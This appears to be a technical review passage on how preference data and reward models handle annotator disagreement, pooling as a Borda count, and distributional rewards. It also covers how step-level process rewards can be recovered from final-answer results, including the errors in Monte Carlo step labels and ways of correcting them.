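*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of real disagreements. The researchers obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could call a preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators favored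 different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

They then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
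| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
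| Errors | False claims, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. In another example, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), a request that can be read in more than one reasonable way. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it shows a command prompt and waits for input.

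Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste explains most disagreements, with factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts affecting over 75% of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. Two responses can differ in length without that being why annotators disagreed. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The datasets also have no repeat labels, so some of the splits over length could come from annotators who would choose differently if asked again.

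### Do reward models notice a split?

Real differences of opinion mostly don't show up in a reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, which predicted helpfulness scores directly, scored pairs that divided annotators much more like pairs with an agreed winner than like ties. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and by 1.34 points when each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, the difference was 0.86.

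Even when Bradley-Terry models were trained on all the labels, small margins didn't identify the divisive pairs, although an evenly split vote calls for a margin of zero. The models' AUROC, here the chance of ranking a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, was between 0.44 and 0.49, while guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, training on all the labels made the models less confident even on pairs where annotators agreed, lowering the average predicted probability of the higher-scoring response from 79% to 67%. A reward model has to predict margins for new pairs from their text, and these models evidently hadn't learned which differences divide people.

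AI judges did no better at recognizing disagreement. A language model comparing MultiPref responses declared a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When annotators were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favored the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer trains a model to refuse whenever some users would want it to, the model will therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses such a judge.

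Later studies mostly confirm that disagreement is widespread, though good data are still scarce. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many labels for each pair of responses to open-ended requests and found that annotators sometimes split almost evenly across every option on the scale. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its screened experts. The two groups often differed on individual pairs, but a ranking of only a few models could hide this. The study could not repeat the comparison on HelpSteer2, because the public release had no annotator identities, or on PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries, because no two people rated the same item.

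In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, rather than which was best. Three people judged each prompt. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses won majority approval, and picking a single winner would have hidden the others. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can defensibly be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

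The 79% shows how much information a forced choice discards when people would accept either answer. It doesn't by itself show that participants had different cultural viewpoints, because if they had accepted responses independently at random at their actual rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses.

### Pooled preferences and the Borda count

Training that ignores who gave each label still combines people's opinions in some way, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, their mood, or the version of the instructions they read.

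With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. This score doesn't reflect how much is at stake for the people who are outvoted.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to most users and extremely valuable to a few. Suppose including it costs 80% of users 1 point and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 points. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points, but four in five annotators choose the answer without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

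Pooling avoids this problem if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Bradley-Terry ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition. A divisive feature violates it because people then disagree much more about some responses than others. In general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to essentially any smooth model of choice with at least two kinds of user, and shows that DPO also follows the Borda count.

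In one of their examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for medium. But medium beats either of them with 50.3% of the vote, so DPO would favor a length that no one feels strongly about. In another example, raising a mediocre third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse DPO's ranking of the other two. Collecting more labels wouldn't fix this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes another known fault of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

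But ignoring intensity has an advantage, because giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Annotators can still gain influence by misreporting, since voters under Borda voting can benefit from ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they really would.

### Sixty percent like "mate"

In the running example, suppose every annotator values "Canberra" over "Sydney" at +3. They differ on tone. For 60% of them, a chatty answer is worth 2 points more than a formal one, and for the other 40% it is worth 2 points less. When two answers name the same city and differ only in tone, the chatty one wins with probability

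0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−2) = 57.6%,

so the Bradley-Terry model fits a tone score of ln(0.576/0.424) = 0.31. Nobody holds this value. It isn't even the average, which is 0.4. A projection then divides the 0.31 among "Oh, that's", "mate!" and the other words that set the tone.

The fitted score depends mostly on how many people are on each side:

| Chattiness is worth, to 60% | To the other 40% | Average value | Chatty answer wins | Fitted score |
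|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +0.4 | 57.6% | +0.31 |
| +6 | −6 | +1.2 | 60.0% | +0.40 |
| +2 | −6 | −1.2 | 52.9% | +0.12 |

Tripling how strongly everyone feels barely changes the score. In the last row, the minority dislikes "mate" so much that the average is clearly negative, yet the tokens still get a small positive reward.

Disagreement about tone also weakens the reward for the correct city, though less, because all the annotators agree on the city. If they only compare answers that match in tone, the city's fitted score is the correct 3. Suppose instead that the dataset has four answers, with each city in each tone, and annotators compare every pair equally often. A model that adds one score for the city and one for the tone then fits about 2.3 for the city, almost a quarter too low, and 0.31 for the tone. The city's score falls because an annotator who loves chatty answers picks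 "Oh, that's Sydney, mate!" over the formal Canberra answer 27% of the time, and each of those labels lowers the score for "Canberra" as well as the score for formal wording.

Even a tone score of 0.31 can have a large effect on the model's behavior. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the odds of the chatty answer by exp(0.31/β). Suppose the city is settled and the reference model was equally likely to write either tone. At the optimum with β = 0.1, a common setting, the trained model would be chatty 96% of the time. It would match the 57.6% vote only at β = 1. So the contested tokens' rewards shrink towards zero, but the model's behavior still moves most of the way to the majority's taste. The 40% of people who dislike "mate" would see it in nearly every answer.

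These calculations assume that the reward model can separate tone from everything else. The AUROC results above suggest that real reward models often can't identify which features are contested. If so, the shrinkage would also affect features on which people agree.

### Reward models with more than one opinion

A reward model can predict the range of scores that different people might give a response, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, without showing the model which was which. They then compared how models ranked pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. A model that predicted a range of scores did so in 32% of pairs when it ranked responses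 by their average score, but in 13% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the lowest scores makes sense for safety, where one strong objection may be reason enough to reject a response, but not for choosing a tone, since a few people dislike almost any style.

Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on all the annotators' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference. A model that predicted a mean and a variance identified divisive pairs with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response as accurately as Bradley-Terry. A model that predicted the full distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance, which is 0.5, but such models would still miss many divisive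 pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible model and finds that its predictions more often have several peaks when annotators are polarized.

Preference pairs don't fully determine the spread, however. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix this by asking two absolute questions about each response, such as whether it is better than "bad" and better than "normal". If the thresholds are at 0 and 2, and 84% of people would put a response above 0 but only 16% above 2, then its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In their experiments, though, reward models and AI judges answered these questions, so the recovered spread may partly reflect how those models score responses and not the range of human opinion. Chidambaram,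 Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for collecting richer comparisons than a choice between two responses.

All these models describe whole responses, and variance in people's scores is harder to divide among tokens than a single score. Suppose "Oh, that's" and "mate!" each add 1 to a response's score for 60% of people and subtract 1 for the rest. If the same people like both, the variance of the total is 3.84, twice the sum of the separate variances (1.92). Splitting the variance between tokens therefore requires knowing which tokens the same people like, and anonymous labels don't show this.

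### Token scores for each person

Methods that do work token by token tend to start from something other than preferences. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, compute how much a user's profile changes the probability of each token:

log P(token | profile, prompt, earlier tokens) − log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

Giving high-scoring tokens more weight during training improved personalized writing by over 10% on average. If a profile mentions that the user jokes with strangers, "mate" would probably score highly and "Canberra" would not. But the formula measures what a model predicts for this user, so a high score doesn't establish that the user would prefer the answer with "mate" in it.

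Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, keep separate token rewards for each person. A language model represents each person, and a token's reward for that person is β times the log of the probability their model gives it. They then search for the statement that gives the least satisfied person the highest total reward. These statements had better worst-case scores than those from several other methods, including the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and puts them to a vote.

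This rule is open to a theoretical objection if the rewards come from preferences. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, but it can change who counts as least satisfied. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this kind of ambiguity. Blair and Larson's rewards don't allow such a constant to be added, because probabilities must add up to 1. But a person whose model spreads its probability over many phrasings may look dissatisfied with all of them.

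Another approach might keep disagreements about tone from affecting the reward for "Canberra". *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) covers training with several rewards at once, such as one for a database query's format and another for its result. The method replays a response with and without the information behind each reward, and sends that reward mainly to the tokens whose predictions change. A separate reward for tone could go to the tone words in the same way. However, the paper's rewards came from automatic checks, and annotators who give one overall label don't rate tone separately.

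### Learning each annotator's reasons

Asking annotators for reasons would supply some of the missing information. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained models to predict both the label a particular annotator would choose and the explanation they would write. They used VariErr, the entailment dataset in which four annotators explained each of their labels. Hong and colleagues found that annotators have individual habits of reasoning, which such a model could learn.

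Sarumi and colleagues give each annotator a learned vector and combine it with basic demographic details and the text. In their better version, a small network passes this representation to a language model, which writes an explanation. They report a macro F1 score (accuracy averaged over the three labels) of 93.9, compared with 70.5 for an earlier model without explanations, and they attribute the gain to the explanations.

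That interpretation is doubtful. The label predictor was frozen while the explanation model trained, so the explanations couldn't have improved it. The more likely causes are differences in how the researchers trained or evaluated the two systems. The generated explanations were only moderately close to what the annotators had written, with an average semantic similarity of 53 out of 100. The study also had four annotators, three of them Chinese master's students, so it can't separate the effect of an annotator's background from that of their personal habits.

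VariErr has another feature that preference datasets could copy. After the first round, the annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Annotators who reject their own explanation probably made a slip the first time, but when people who chose a different label accept an explanation, it probably reflects a real difference of interpretation. For preferences, an annotator could write "too chatty" or "wrong city" beside the choice, and a colleague could accept "too chatty" as a reason without sharing the taste. These reasons wouldn't give a number for each token, but they would show whether the label had anything to do with "Canberra".

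### One averaged model or several?

The main argument for averaging is that a developer often has to release one model without knowing who will use it. On matters of truth or safety, a common standard may also be better than giving each user what they like. Pooled labels can also work well enough. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots in commercial use, reward models trained on single labels, including conflicting ones, still did well on pairs where three annotators had agreed. That test favors pooling, though, because it leaves out every pair on which the annotators disagreed.

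The argument for averaging also supports anonymous labels less than it seems to. Shirali and colleagues favor a single model trained on the average of everyone's rewards, but they prove that anonymous comparisons can't identify that average. To find it, a developer has to know which labels came from the same person. Two labels from each annotator are enough to partially correct DPO, but any DPO-style loss that is guaranteed to reach the right answer can learn only from pairs on which all types of user agree. To use the rest of the data, a developer has to train separate reward models and average them afterwards.

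Averaging separate scores can give a careful annotator with mild tastes more weight than a careless one with strong tastes. Under Bradley-Terry, a score of +6 means that someone chooses very consistently, which could reflect strong feelings or just careful reading. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids fixing how much one group's scores count against another's by treating each group's preferences as a separate goal. It looks for models that can't be improved for one group without making things worse for another. Someone still has to choose among the many models that meet this condition.

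For the Canberra question, there is little reason to average annotators' preferences about tone, because one model can write both chatty and formal answers and the user can ask for either. Training should teach the model to firmly prefer the right city in either tone. Keeping an identifier for each annotator takes almost no effort and makes it possible to separate the two tone preferences later, but comparing answers that match in tone would protect the preference for "Canberra" even without identifiers.

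## How accurately can step judgments be recovered from whole-response results?

Whole-response results are often good enough to train a better model, but they are a poor guide to whether any particular step is right, even if every label is correct and all annotators agree. The amount of data needed for training depends largely on how the steps combine. If the quality of a response is the sum of its steps' rewards, learning from totals takes moderately more data than learning from step rewards, but the amount can become prohibitive if a single wrong step ruins the response.

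Most of the experiments are in mathematics, where a response is a written solution and its result is whether the final answer is correct. This lets researchers compare step scores with the truth.

### Learning from totals

Suppose a solution has H steps and each step deserves some reward, but the dataset records only the total for each of n solutions. A natural method is to find step rewards whose sums are as close as possible to the recorded totals, then train a model on those step rewards.

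Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a guarantee for this method. For a policy π (a rule for choosing the next step), let J(π) be the average total under the true rewards and Ĵ(π) the average total under the learned ones. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C · L / n).

L grows slowly with the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures *coverage*, or how well the data represent what the policy does. For each step that could follow each situation, we divide how often the policy takes that step by how often the dataset contains it. C is the largest of these ratios.

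This guarantee depends on C, which can stay small even for long solutions because it compares single steps rather than complete solutions. Suppose every solution in the dataset makes ten random choices between two options, and we want to evaluate a policy that always makes the same ten choices. The policy makes each choice twice as often as the dataset does, so C is 2, but only one solution in 1,024 contains all ten choices. Earlier theory suggested that the difficulty of learning from totals might depend on the figure of 1,024, which doubles with every extra step. Jia and colleagues showed that C is enough, so learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows as a power of H.

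C is small in this example only because different routes lead to the same situation. In a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, so once two texts differ, they stay different. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for tokens, C essentially turns back into the ratio for whole responses. Their result suits robots better, since a robot can reach the same position by many paths. It could also apply to reasoning if we treated two solutions that have both derived x = 5 as being in the same situation, even if they are worded differently.

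### A correct total doesn't certify a step

The theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward, but a learned reward can have the right totals while its step rewards are wrong.

Suppose solutions can begin in two ways and end in two ways, and all of them pass through the same midpoint. If the learned reward is 0.1 too high for one beginning and 0.1 too low for one ending, the errors cancel in the solution that combines them. But two of the other three solutions have the wrong total, so the errors can be detected with enough data. Jia and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of recombination of beginnings and endings. If the reward is instead 0.1 too high for both beginnings and 0.1 too low for both endings, all four totals are right and the errors stay hidden, as with any shaping.

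### The price of leaving out the step rewards

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each solution. Each of a solution's H steps earns a reward from 0 to 1, so totals range from 0 to H. When the data has good coverage, the learner needs about H⁴/ε² solutions to get within ε of the best possible average total. They proved that this many are enough and that some problems need this many, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε², so recording only totals increases the data needed by a factor of H.

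The proof of the lower bound uses a simple problem with two choices at each step, in which every solution passes through the same situations regardless of the choices made. The only difficulty is that one number has to stand in for H numbers.

Ren and Xie proved, however, that if a solution succeeds only when every step is right, the number of solutions needed can grow like 2^H, even with good coverage. Their hard case works like a combination lock with two settings on each dial. Nearly every random attempt fails, and each failure rules out only that one combination. With step labels, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because if one setting on a dial is wrong, the other is right.

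| What the result depends on | What the dataset records | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step rewards | Every step's reward | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sum of step rewards | Only the total | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| Every step being right | Only success or failure | 256 | 281 trillion |

The first two rows allow an error of a tenth of the maximum total and leave out constants, so they show only how the data requirement grows. The last row gives the minimum implied by Ren and Xie's bound for a success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible. The lock requires a manageable amount of data at ten steps, but more than anyone could collect at fifty.

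Ren and Xie also describe rules other than a plain sum for which learning remains feasible. Roughly, noticeably different step rewards must lead to noticeably different results. The all-steps rule violates this condition because once one step fails, the result is the same regardless of the other steps.

### From totals to preferences

Both papers extend their results to preferences by replacing the recorded totals with choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ren and Xie's guarantee keeps the same leading dependence on H. It is only an upper bound, so less data may be enough for preferences between long responses.

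The constants can be large, however. Jia and colleagues' error bound contains the factor V·e^(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. Raising V from 1 to 3 makes the factor about 164 times as large. They describe this exponential growth as a basic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. If one response is far better than the other, almost everyone chooses it, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is.

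These theorems also assume that one true reward function produced all the labels, so they don't cover lasting differences of opinion or a constant rate of careless mistakes.

### How bad is the all-steps case in practice?

The combination lock is a worst case, and real training data are usually much more informative. A language model that solves half its problems does better than random guessing, and each correct solution suggests that all of its steps were acceptable.

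It is still hard to tell from a failed solution which step was wrong. Suppose solutions have 50 steps, each step is independently wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. About 60% of solutions succeed. When one fails, the probability that a given step was wrong rises from 1% to only 2.5%, and it is the same for all 50 steps. To narrow down which steps are wrong, a developer would need many solutions that share some steps and differ in others.

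Even with step labels, we still have to decide how to combine them. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time. Adding up step rewards could therefore make a model look much better than it is.

In this example, making each step more reliable would improve both the average number of right steps and the success rate, so the two goals don't conflict. They can conflict when mistakes cluster. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step solution averages 99 right steps and never succeeds. A model that makes no mistakes in half its solutions and ten in each of the others averages 95 right steps but succeeds half the time. Training on the sum of the step scores would favor the first model.

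Training directly for complete success gives a weak learning signal while the model still makes many mistakes. At 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the signal is about 0.6% as strong as that from the sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards complete success as the model improves.

### Early steps are the hardest to judge

Final results contain less information about early steps than about late ones, because whatever happens in between can hide an early step's effect.

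Suppose each step has a 5% chance of switching a solution between on track and off track, through a new mistake or a repair. The gap in success rates between solutions that were on track at a given point and those that were off track then shrinks by a tenth with every later step. After ten more steps the gap is 35 percentage points, and about 30 solutions of each kind would usually be enough to detect it. After 50 more steps the gap is half a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 150,000 solutions of each kind.

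Emadi proves a general version of this. If k steps remain after the step we want to judge, the number of final results needed is at least proportional to

1 / (η^k · Δ²).

Δ² measures how much the solution's state right after a step differs depending on whether the step was right or wrong. η is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. With Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, we could judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Collecting more results helps very little, since doubling the number extends this range by fewer than seven steps even at η = 0.9.

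This exponential growth seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, and Emadi explains that the coverage condition in their theorem doesn't hold in this setting. The two results also answer different questions. If a step's influence on the result has faded to half a percentage point, it is nearly impossible to judge from results, but misjudging it also costs at most half a percentage point of success. A developer who cares only about final answers can tolerate that. Someone who needs to know whether the reasoning is sound can't. (The combination lock offers no such comfort, because every one of its steps is decisive.)

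Emadi's remedy is to check a few intermediate steps. Evenly spaced checks work best when information fades at a constant rate. If the information reaches 32 steps, a 100-step solution needs at least three checks, which is far less work than labelling every step.

### Scoring a step by what happens next

Developers often want a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, but paying people to label steps is expensive. If the problems have known answers, a language model can generate the labels. The model is given the solution up to a certain step and writes several continuations, and the step's score is the share of them that reach the correct answer. This is a *Monte Carlo* estimate, meaning that it estimates a probability by repeated random sampling. Many projects then label a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds and incorrect otherwise.

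Here is an example based on a problem in Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The question asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly finds that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and answers 3 + 481 = 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the right answer is 40. Suppose a model writes eight continuations from each step, with these invented results:

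| Last step written | Is the step right? | Continuations that reach 40 | Monte Carlo label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10101 = 3 × 3367" | Yes | 5 of 8 | Right |
| "3367 = 7 × 481" | Yes | 3 of 8 | Right |
| "481 is prime" | No | 1 of 8 | Right |
| "So the largest prime factor is 481" | No | 0 of 8 | Wrong |

One continuation after the false claim went back, factored 481 and reached 40, so the method counts the false claim as correct and places the first mistake one step too late. A weaker model could cause the opposite error. If none of its eight continuations after "3367 = 7 × 481" factored 481, the method would label that correct step "wrong".

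Both errors also appear in the scores of trained process reward models. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave the false claim about 481 a score of 88.9 out of 100, while a model trained on labels corrected in two ways gave it 35.8. In another solution, the first model gave a correct conversion from base 3 only 40.3, and the second gave it 89.1.

### More continuations can make it worse

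If a single continuation succeeds with probability r, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)^N. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study the reliability of labels based on whether at least one continuation succeeds.

| Type of step | Success rate of one continuation | Labelled right with 8 | Labelled right with 16 |
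|---|---|---|---|
| Right step, easy problem | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Right step, hard problem | 10% | 57% | 81% |
| Wrong step that the model sometimes repairs | 10% | 57% | 81% |
| Wrong step that the model rarely repairs | 1% | 8% | 15% |

The middle two rows are identical. A right step on a hard problem may have the same success rate as a wrong step that the model can repair, and then no number of continuations can distinguish them. Going from 8 to 16 continuations makes the method more likely to mark both steps as correct.

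Comparing the success rate after a step with the model's success rate on the whole question resolves some of these cases. If the model succeeds 10% of the time after the step, the step has probably done no harm if the model also solves the question 10% of the time from scratch, but it is probably wrong if the model solves the question 80% of the time from scratch. *EpicPRM*, the method in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025), counts a step as right if the success rate after it is more than half the rate from scratch. A wrong step that the model usually repairs would still pass under this rule.

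Emadi warns that continuations from the same starting point tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, even 500 of them provide only as much information as five independent ones. This warning applies when the goal is to judge the step itself, because the continuations all share the model's systematic errors, and sampling more of them won't remove those. Continuations that a model samples independently still give an efficient estimate of that model's own success rate.

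### Success rates are risky as rewards

Training can produce a suboptimal policy if a developer uses success rates directly as step rewards, even when those rates are perfectly accurate. Jia and colleagues proved that the best policy under such rewards can fall short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum total reward.

Suppose a problem has a routine approach and a clever one, each with two steps. On the routine approach, the model that writes the continuations succeeds 90% of the time after either step. On the clever approach, it succeeds only 50% of the time after the first step, because it often misses the second, but it always succeeds when given both steps. Training that rewards the sum of these success rates would favor the routine approach (1.8) over the clever one (1.5), even though a response that takes both clever steps always succeeds.

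Rewarding each step by the *change* in the success rate solves this. If the model starts at 60%, the changes add up to 0.3 for the routine approach and 0.4 for the clever one. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding these changes, known as advantages, leads to the best policy whichever model writes the continuations. But the same step will have different advantages when a weak model writes the continuations than when a strong one does, so this guarantee too covers training and not whether a step's score is correct.

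### Which errors come from annotators?

In the example with 481, the errors came from the projection, because later text was used to judge an earlier step. The answer key was right, and every continuation was labelled correctly.

| Error in a step label | Where it comes from | Effect of more continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps look wrong because the answer key is wrong | Annotator | None |
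| A wrong step looks right because wrong reasoning still led to the right answer | Checking only the final answer | None or worse |
| A wrong step looks right because later text repaired it | Projection | Worse if one success is enough |
| A right step looks wrong because later text failed | Projection | Better if one success is enough |
| The measured success rate is off by chance | Projection | Better |

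A single annotator mistake can also become dozens of wrong step labels. If the answer key is wrong, correct continuations are marked wrong from the start, so the method is likely to place the first mistake at step one and treat the whole solution as wrong.

Projecting whole-response results onto individual steps creates errors that depend on how hard the question is and how well the model repairs its mistakes, so the step judgments can be systematically biased even when the original labels contain no noise.

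### How often the labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with human step labels, using seven language models to write the continuations. The labels matched in only 61.0% to 66.5% of cases, including matches by chance. Labels from larger models didn't match more often. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

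Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked at where the errors occur. They had four language models write eight continuations from every step of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. They also had each model attempt each question 16 times from scratch to see how often it could solve it.

On questions that a model seldom solved, it tended to place the first mistake too early, as one would expect if correct steps get blamed for later failures. On questions that it usually solved, its misplaced labels were mostly late and often close to the true mistake. The more capable Qwen models' late placements were most common on questions they usually solved, because they can repair mistakes there, while Llama models' late placements were spread more evenly.

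This pattern suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem, because while they will mark fewer correct steps as wrong, they will probably also fix more of the steps that are wrong.

Li and colleagues' dataset of problems with images has 3.17 million steps, with 16 continuations for each. A step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, so only 3.57% of steps are labeled wrong. They didn't compare these labels with human ones, so the error rate is unknown, but they did try stricter rules. On one of their two models, requiring at least two successful continuations lowered the trained model's score on a test with human step labels from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0. Using the success rate itself as the training target gave 61.5. The other model showed the same pattern. Steps with one or two successes evidently include many right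 steps on hard problems, as well as wrong steps that a continuation happened to correct.

### What the corrections gained

To correct these errors, Xie and colleagues first used a language model to read the successful continuations and discard those that had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step being judged. This filter addresses only wrong steps that get credit, and it raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 69.3%. They then trained a process reward model in several rounds, replacing a step's label with the model's score whenever the two differed by more than a set amount.

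Ding and colleagues mostly used questions that the labelling model could solve fairly often. They also softened the labels near the apparent first mistake, because the true first mistake is often a step or two earlier. For these steps, they divided the Monte Carlo score by the model's success rate on the whole question. If two of eight continuations succeed and the model solves the question half the time, the label is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

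The table shows results on ProcessBench, the collection of 3,400 solutions. All the models started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. F1 here combines two accuracies: how often a model finds the exact first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it finds no mistake in a correct one. The last two columns give these accuracies for the two hardest of the four problem sets.

| Step labels used in training | Average F1 | First mistake found | Correct solutions cleared |
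|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, older Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 4–7% | 94–95% |
| Monte Carlo, Xie and colleagues | 30.4 | 13% | 55–60% |
| The same, with repaired steps relabelled | 44.3 | 21–23% | 56–61% |
| The same, after several rounds of training | 57.4 | 33–36% | 61–62% |
| SCAN, Ding and colleagues | 59.1 | 38–44% | 48–53% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 30–36% | 86–87% |

(The separate accuracies behind the 44.3 imply an average of about 47, so that figure may contain a slip.)

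These are large gains, and with corrections, labels made without human effort can match human labels on average. Ding and colleagues report an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the lower figure is for a model with no training on step labels. The comparison with older Monte Carlo data, at 28.9, is fairer, and the gain is still large.

SCAN's model did worse on the hardest problems than its average suggests. It wrongly found a mistake in about half of the correct solutions, compared with about one in seven for the model trained on human labels. Monte Carlo labels have the same bias against correct steps on hard questions, so the corrections may not have removed it completely. The model trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite bias and missed nearly all the mistakes. The direction of the bias seems to depend on how a project made its labels.

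Better step scores also improve final answers much less than you would expect from the F1 scores. Xie and colleagues had process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem. The model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels picked a correct solution 71.5% of the time, which is worse than taking a single solution with no selection (72.7%). With both corrections, it reached 75.9%, about the same as choosing the most common answer among the eight (75.8%).

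Li and colleagues discarded data instead of correcting labels. They favored solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose steps labeled right have high success rates. One model scored 65.5 when trained on the best 10% of solutions by this measure, slightly above its 65.1 with the full dataset. The other model needed about 25% to match the full dataset. In these experiments, clean labels seem to help more than additional ones.

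### The case for human step labels

The classic argument for paying people to label steps comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at OpenAI collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, the PRM800K dataset in the table above, and used them to train a reward model. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the model selected a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

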